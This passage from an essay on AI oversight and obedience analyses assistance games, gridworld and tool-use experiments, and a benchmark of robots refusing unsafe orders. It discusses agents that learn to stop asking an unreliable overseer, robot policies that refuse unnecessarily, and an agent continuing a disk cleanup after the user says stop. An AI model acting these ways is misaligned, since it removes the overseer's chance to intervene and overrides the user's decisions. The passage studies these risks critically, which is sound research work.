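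Both players learn from the same reward, which penalises unsafe actions and applies a small penalty for asking and for overseeing. Any change that benefits the agent therefore also benefits the human by this measure. A more general theorem allows their rewards to differ somewhat. Under it, a switch from asking to playing that benefits the agent still can't harm the human, provided that the game has a suitable shared structure and the human gains no separate benefit from being asked.

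The guarantee can weaken quickly when the players' rewards differ. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, the human's loss can reach 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 4 units, or 40 times the penalty for asking in Overman and Bayati's gridworld.

In that gridworld, an agent had learned efficient routes before the researchers added lava to the map. The simulated overseer could identify only immediately dangerous moves, which it replaced with random safe ones. After training, the agent reached its goal without entering the lava, and the players intervened in about 28% of steps.

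Overman and Bayati also tested the method on 144 office and household scenarios in which a language model uses software tools. In one, a user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. The agent asked 99.4% of the time at risky points and 3.9% of the time at safe ones in scenarios held back from training. A second language model played the human, so the test shows that two models can learn to coordinate but doesn't show that people would oversee an agent this reliably.

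The human's reliability still matters, even though the method has no β. Suppose the backup agent faces the gridworld's penalties of 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 for asking. By a rough one-step calculation, if a deletion has a 1% risk of being unsafe, asking is worthwhile when the overseer catches more than a fifth of unsafe deletions. If she catches fewer, the agent learns to stop asking, and she can then no longer intervene. Overman and Bayati chose to let the human intervene only when asked, to model settings where forced intervention is too burdensome or impossible.

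The designers must also specify in advance which actions are unsafe. If they leave out shared folders, the agent has no reason to ask before deleting one. An objection based on something the designers forgot is therefore as vulnerable to being discounted here as in a Bayesian agent with missing hypotheses.

### Does an obedient agent repeat human mistakes?

Milli and colleagues object that a blindly obedient robot can never do better than the person who commands it. *When Robots Say No (2025)* tested a more worrying possibility, that people may order a robot to do something unsafe. The benchmark compared simulated robots over 100 episodes:

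| Robot's policy | Unsafe behaviour | Refusals per episode | Share of refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 70.2% | 0 | None |
| Refuse when the risk is high | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% |
| Policy learned by reinforcement | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% |

Always complying was clearly the worst policy. The learned policy was the safest, but it refused nearly twice as often as the simple rule, and more of its refusals were unnecessary.

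This is a good argument against obeying every order, but a weaker one against obeying every request to stop. Refusing a dangerous command and halting on request both result in the robot not acting, so a designer can combine the two rules. For example, the agent may decline to delete a folder if it thinks the user will regret it, but must still stop deleting when she objects. Carey and Everitt likewise accept that designers need to limit users' control when users make harmful requests.

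Mistaken stops still prevent good deletions. For the user with a βu of 2, obeying every stop loses 0.11u per proposed deletion if the agent's 99% confidence is justified, and gains 0.18u if only 70% of its proposals are good. If those are the only two possibilities, obedience is worthwhile when the agent is at least 38% likely to be that overconfident, which is a high probability to assume.

The case for obedience is stronger when the agent's mistakes are more harmful. Suppose a bad deletion does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, and the user still misses 12% of the bad ones. Obedience is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that only 70% of the agent's proposals are good. A strict rule is easiest to defend when an unnecessary stop does little harm and a wrong action can't be undone. Because a mistaken objection can do as much damage as a mistaken action when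 stopping is dangerous, the rule is hardest to defend there.

People may not want literal obedience anyway. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* summarises a study by Horter, Markham and colleagues, *Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?* (2026), as finding that in some circumstances people prefer a machine to follow the intent behind their words rather than the literal preference they expressed.

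That preference supports giving the agent some room to interpret requests, but it doesn't settle who should decide when the person and the agent disagree about her intent. If she asks the agent to tidy her disk, she may be glad it spared the only copy of her thesis. But if she then says stop and the agent carries on because it thinks she wants the space, it is again relying on its own estimate of how often she errs. It could instead pause and ask what she meant, which would respect her intention without treating her objection as a mistake.
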